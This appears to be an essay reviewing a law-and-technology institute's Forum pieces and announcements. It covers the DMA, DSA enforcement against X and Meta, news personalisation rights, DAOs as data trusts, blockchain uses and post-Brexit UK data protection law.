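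None of the Forum pieces in the newsletters is mainly about the DMA, although the institute writes a lot about competition. ALTI has covered it at events instead. *Join us for the first seminar of the academic year* advertised a lecture by Geoffrey Manne, an American competition scholar who sees the DMA as a break with competition law. In his view, competition law was about consumer welfare and innovation, whereas the DMA protects rivals and deliberately holds back the leading platforms. The DMA's defenders could accept some of that description, since its stated aims are fair and contestable markets and the Commission doesn't have to prove harm to consumers in each case. They would say the older approach took too long and consumers gain when rivals have a real chance to compete.

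### Content moderation and the DSA

Catalina Goanta and Jerry Spanakis wrote for the Forum on content moderation and compliance. Schrepel reported only the topic in May 2022, so their conclusions are unknown. The subject has become more pressing since then, because the DSA has made much of content moderation a matter of legal compliance. A regulator can easily check whether a platform explained the removal of a post and let the user complain, but will find it harder to judge whether the decision was right, since that may depend on the language, the context and national law.

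Rebecca Tushnet's Forum piece the following month discussed American attempts to regulate content moderation. Constitutional limits are tighter in the US. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about what to include in a feed can be protected speech, though it sent the cases about Texas and Florida laws back to lower courts.

The Forum published *The European Commission's DSA enforcement show* on 27 October 2023, eight months after the last contributions in the newsletters. It describes how the Commission was supervising the largest platforms "very visibly", through open letters and tweets by Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible. The word "show" in the title suggests some scepticism. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, a scholarly article, later used Breton's interventions as an example of the conflicts over what platforms should do about disinformation.

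The Commission took longer to act formally, opening an investigation into X in December 2023. The DSA Newsletter called this the biggest news of the period. Almost two years later, DSA Observatory's *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (2025) reviewed what the Commission had done about systemic risks and considered how far geopolitics was affecting its decisions. Nine days later, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA.

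The Commission fined X for its misleading blue checkmarks, its poor advertising archive and its obstacles for researchers who wanted data, not for leaving illegal posts online. In October 2025 it had also taken the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users properly explain their appeals against moderation decisions. The duties involved are all fairly specific, which fits Schrepel's point about obligations of means. It is easier to show that an archive is incomplete than that a platform did too little about a risk to elections.

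But a stricter duty could easily do harm, because platforms that had to guarantee that no illegal post ever appeared would probably remove many lawful ones to be safe. An obligation of means is partly a way to avoid that, and not simply a concession to the companies' business models.

Regulators may have some public support for acting against misinformation. In March 2023 ALTI reported on a study, co-written by its member Mark Leiser, in which most respondents were willing to act against misinformation, especially if it was harmful and someone had shared it repeatedly. But the DSA remains contested. Jahangir (2026), in *The Digital Services Act Is a Lightning Rod for Debate*, described it in February as both a benchmark for holding platforms accountable and a political target.

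### The Sarah Eskens interview

Sarah Eskens, an ALTI member, discussed the fundamental rights of news users in a 2022 video interview about her doctoral research. Martien Schaub conducted the interview, which was not a Forum contribution.

In her dissertation, *The fundamental rights of news users* (2021), Eskens asks how EU fundamental rights could guide the regulation of news sites that select articles for each reader. She concludes that readers should be able to stop the personalisation at any moment and change the profile it is based on. She writes that it would be "a stretch" to suggest that personalised news stops people from expressing themselves freely, but that the publisher still has arbitrary power over what they can choose to read.

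In a later interview with VU Amsterdam, Eskens said that enforcing the DSA was crucial and pointed to the manipulation of TikTok's algorithm during Romania's annulled election as a sign that platforms were far from ready.

### Shared data and blockchains

Kelsie Nabben's Forum piece explores how DAOs could improve data management. *Decentralising data governance*, a June 2022 working paper that the podcast Voices of the Data Economy credits to her, develops the idea more fully. She considers whether a DAO could act as a data trust, in which someone manages data on behalf of a group. She examines whether rules written into software could give members more accountability than an ordinary trust, where those who feel cheated can go to court.

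In an invented example, 1,000 people with diabetes pool their glucose monitor readings, and a drug company offers €50,000 for access. If most members vote to accept, the software releases the key to the encrypted data and pays each member €50. No trustee can sell the readings secretly, and everyone can see the result of the vote.

Once the company has the readings, the software can't do much to stop it from copying them or passing them on. The members will need a contract they can enforce in court to prevent that. Nabben's idea is therefore more convincing as an addition to legal protection than as a replacement for it.

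The vote may also be less democratic than it looks. Many DAOs give more votes to people with more tokens, so a few wealthy members could outvote the rest. In *Are decentralised platforms really about to deliver a world without bosses?*, Hsieh reports that power in most DAOs is still rather centralised and that most depend on human judgment and outside platforms. Schrepel similarly says in his Web3 paper that DAOs bring back the pilot. Nabben also worked on these difficulties, with many co-authors, in *Open Problems in DAOs* (De Filippi, Frey and colleagues, 2023).

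Deleting data is another problem. Schrepel notes that Steemit's users can never completely erase a post, because the blockchain keeps its full history. European data protection law often gives people a right to have their data erased. A DAO could store the readings elsewhere and use the blockchain only for votes and permissions, but then its members would again have to trust whoever stores the readings.

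Jason Potts proposed a new kind of intellectual property in "Time-Locked Data Vaults", a Forum piece of 17 February 2022. Judging by the title, data would stay private for a fixed period and then become available, much as an invention does when its patent expires. Schrepel cites the piece to support his claim that Web3 creates shared pools of data that benefit consumers.

Two other contributions from 2022 are about uses of blockchains. Brian Frye wrote about lawsuits over NFTs and how to value the tokens. David Rossati explored blockchain prototypes for the carbon market under the Paris Agreement, in which countries can trade emission reductions. A shared ledger could help stop two countries from counting the same reduction, but someone would still have to check that the reduction had happened. ALTI doesn't say whether Rossati raises this problem.

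(In February 2023 ALTI also announced an article by Tina van der Linden and Tina Shirazi on the EU's crypto-assets regulation. It appeared in the journal *Financial Innovation*, not in the Forum.)

### Data protection in Britain after Brexit

ALTI's Wes Damen may have helped write the response to the British government on data protection, but its authors are unconfirmed. The announcement doesn't include their recommendations. They were probably answering "Data: a new direction", a government consultation on loosening the rules Britain had inherited from the EU. The consultation closed in November 2021.

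A first reform bill failed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. In June 2025, Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which keeps the basic structure of the inherited law but relaxes parts of it. For example, companies have more freedom to let software make important decisions about people without human involvement, but they must tell those affected and let them contest the decision and bring in a human. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive information, such as health data.

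Britain could not loosen the rules without considering the EU. Personal data can move freely from the EU to Britain only while the Commission considers British protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. Without that finding, a Dutch company that sends customer records to a London supplier would need extra safeguards, such as special contract terms. In December 2025, after the new Act had become law, the Commission renewed its approval until December 2031.
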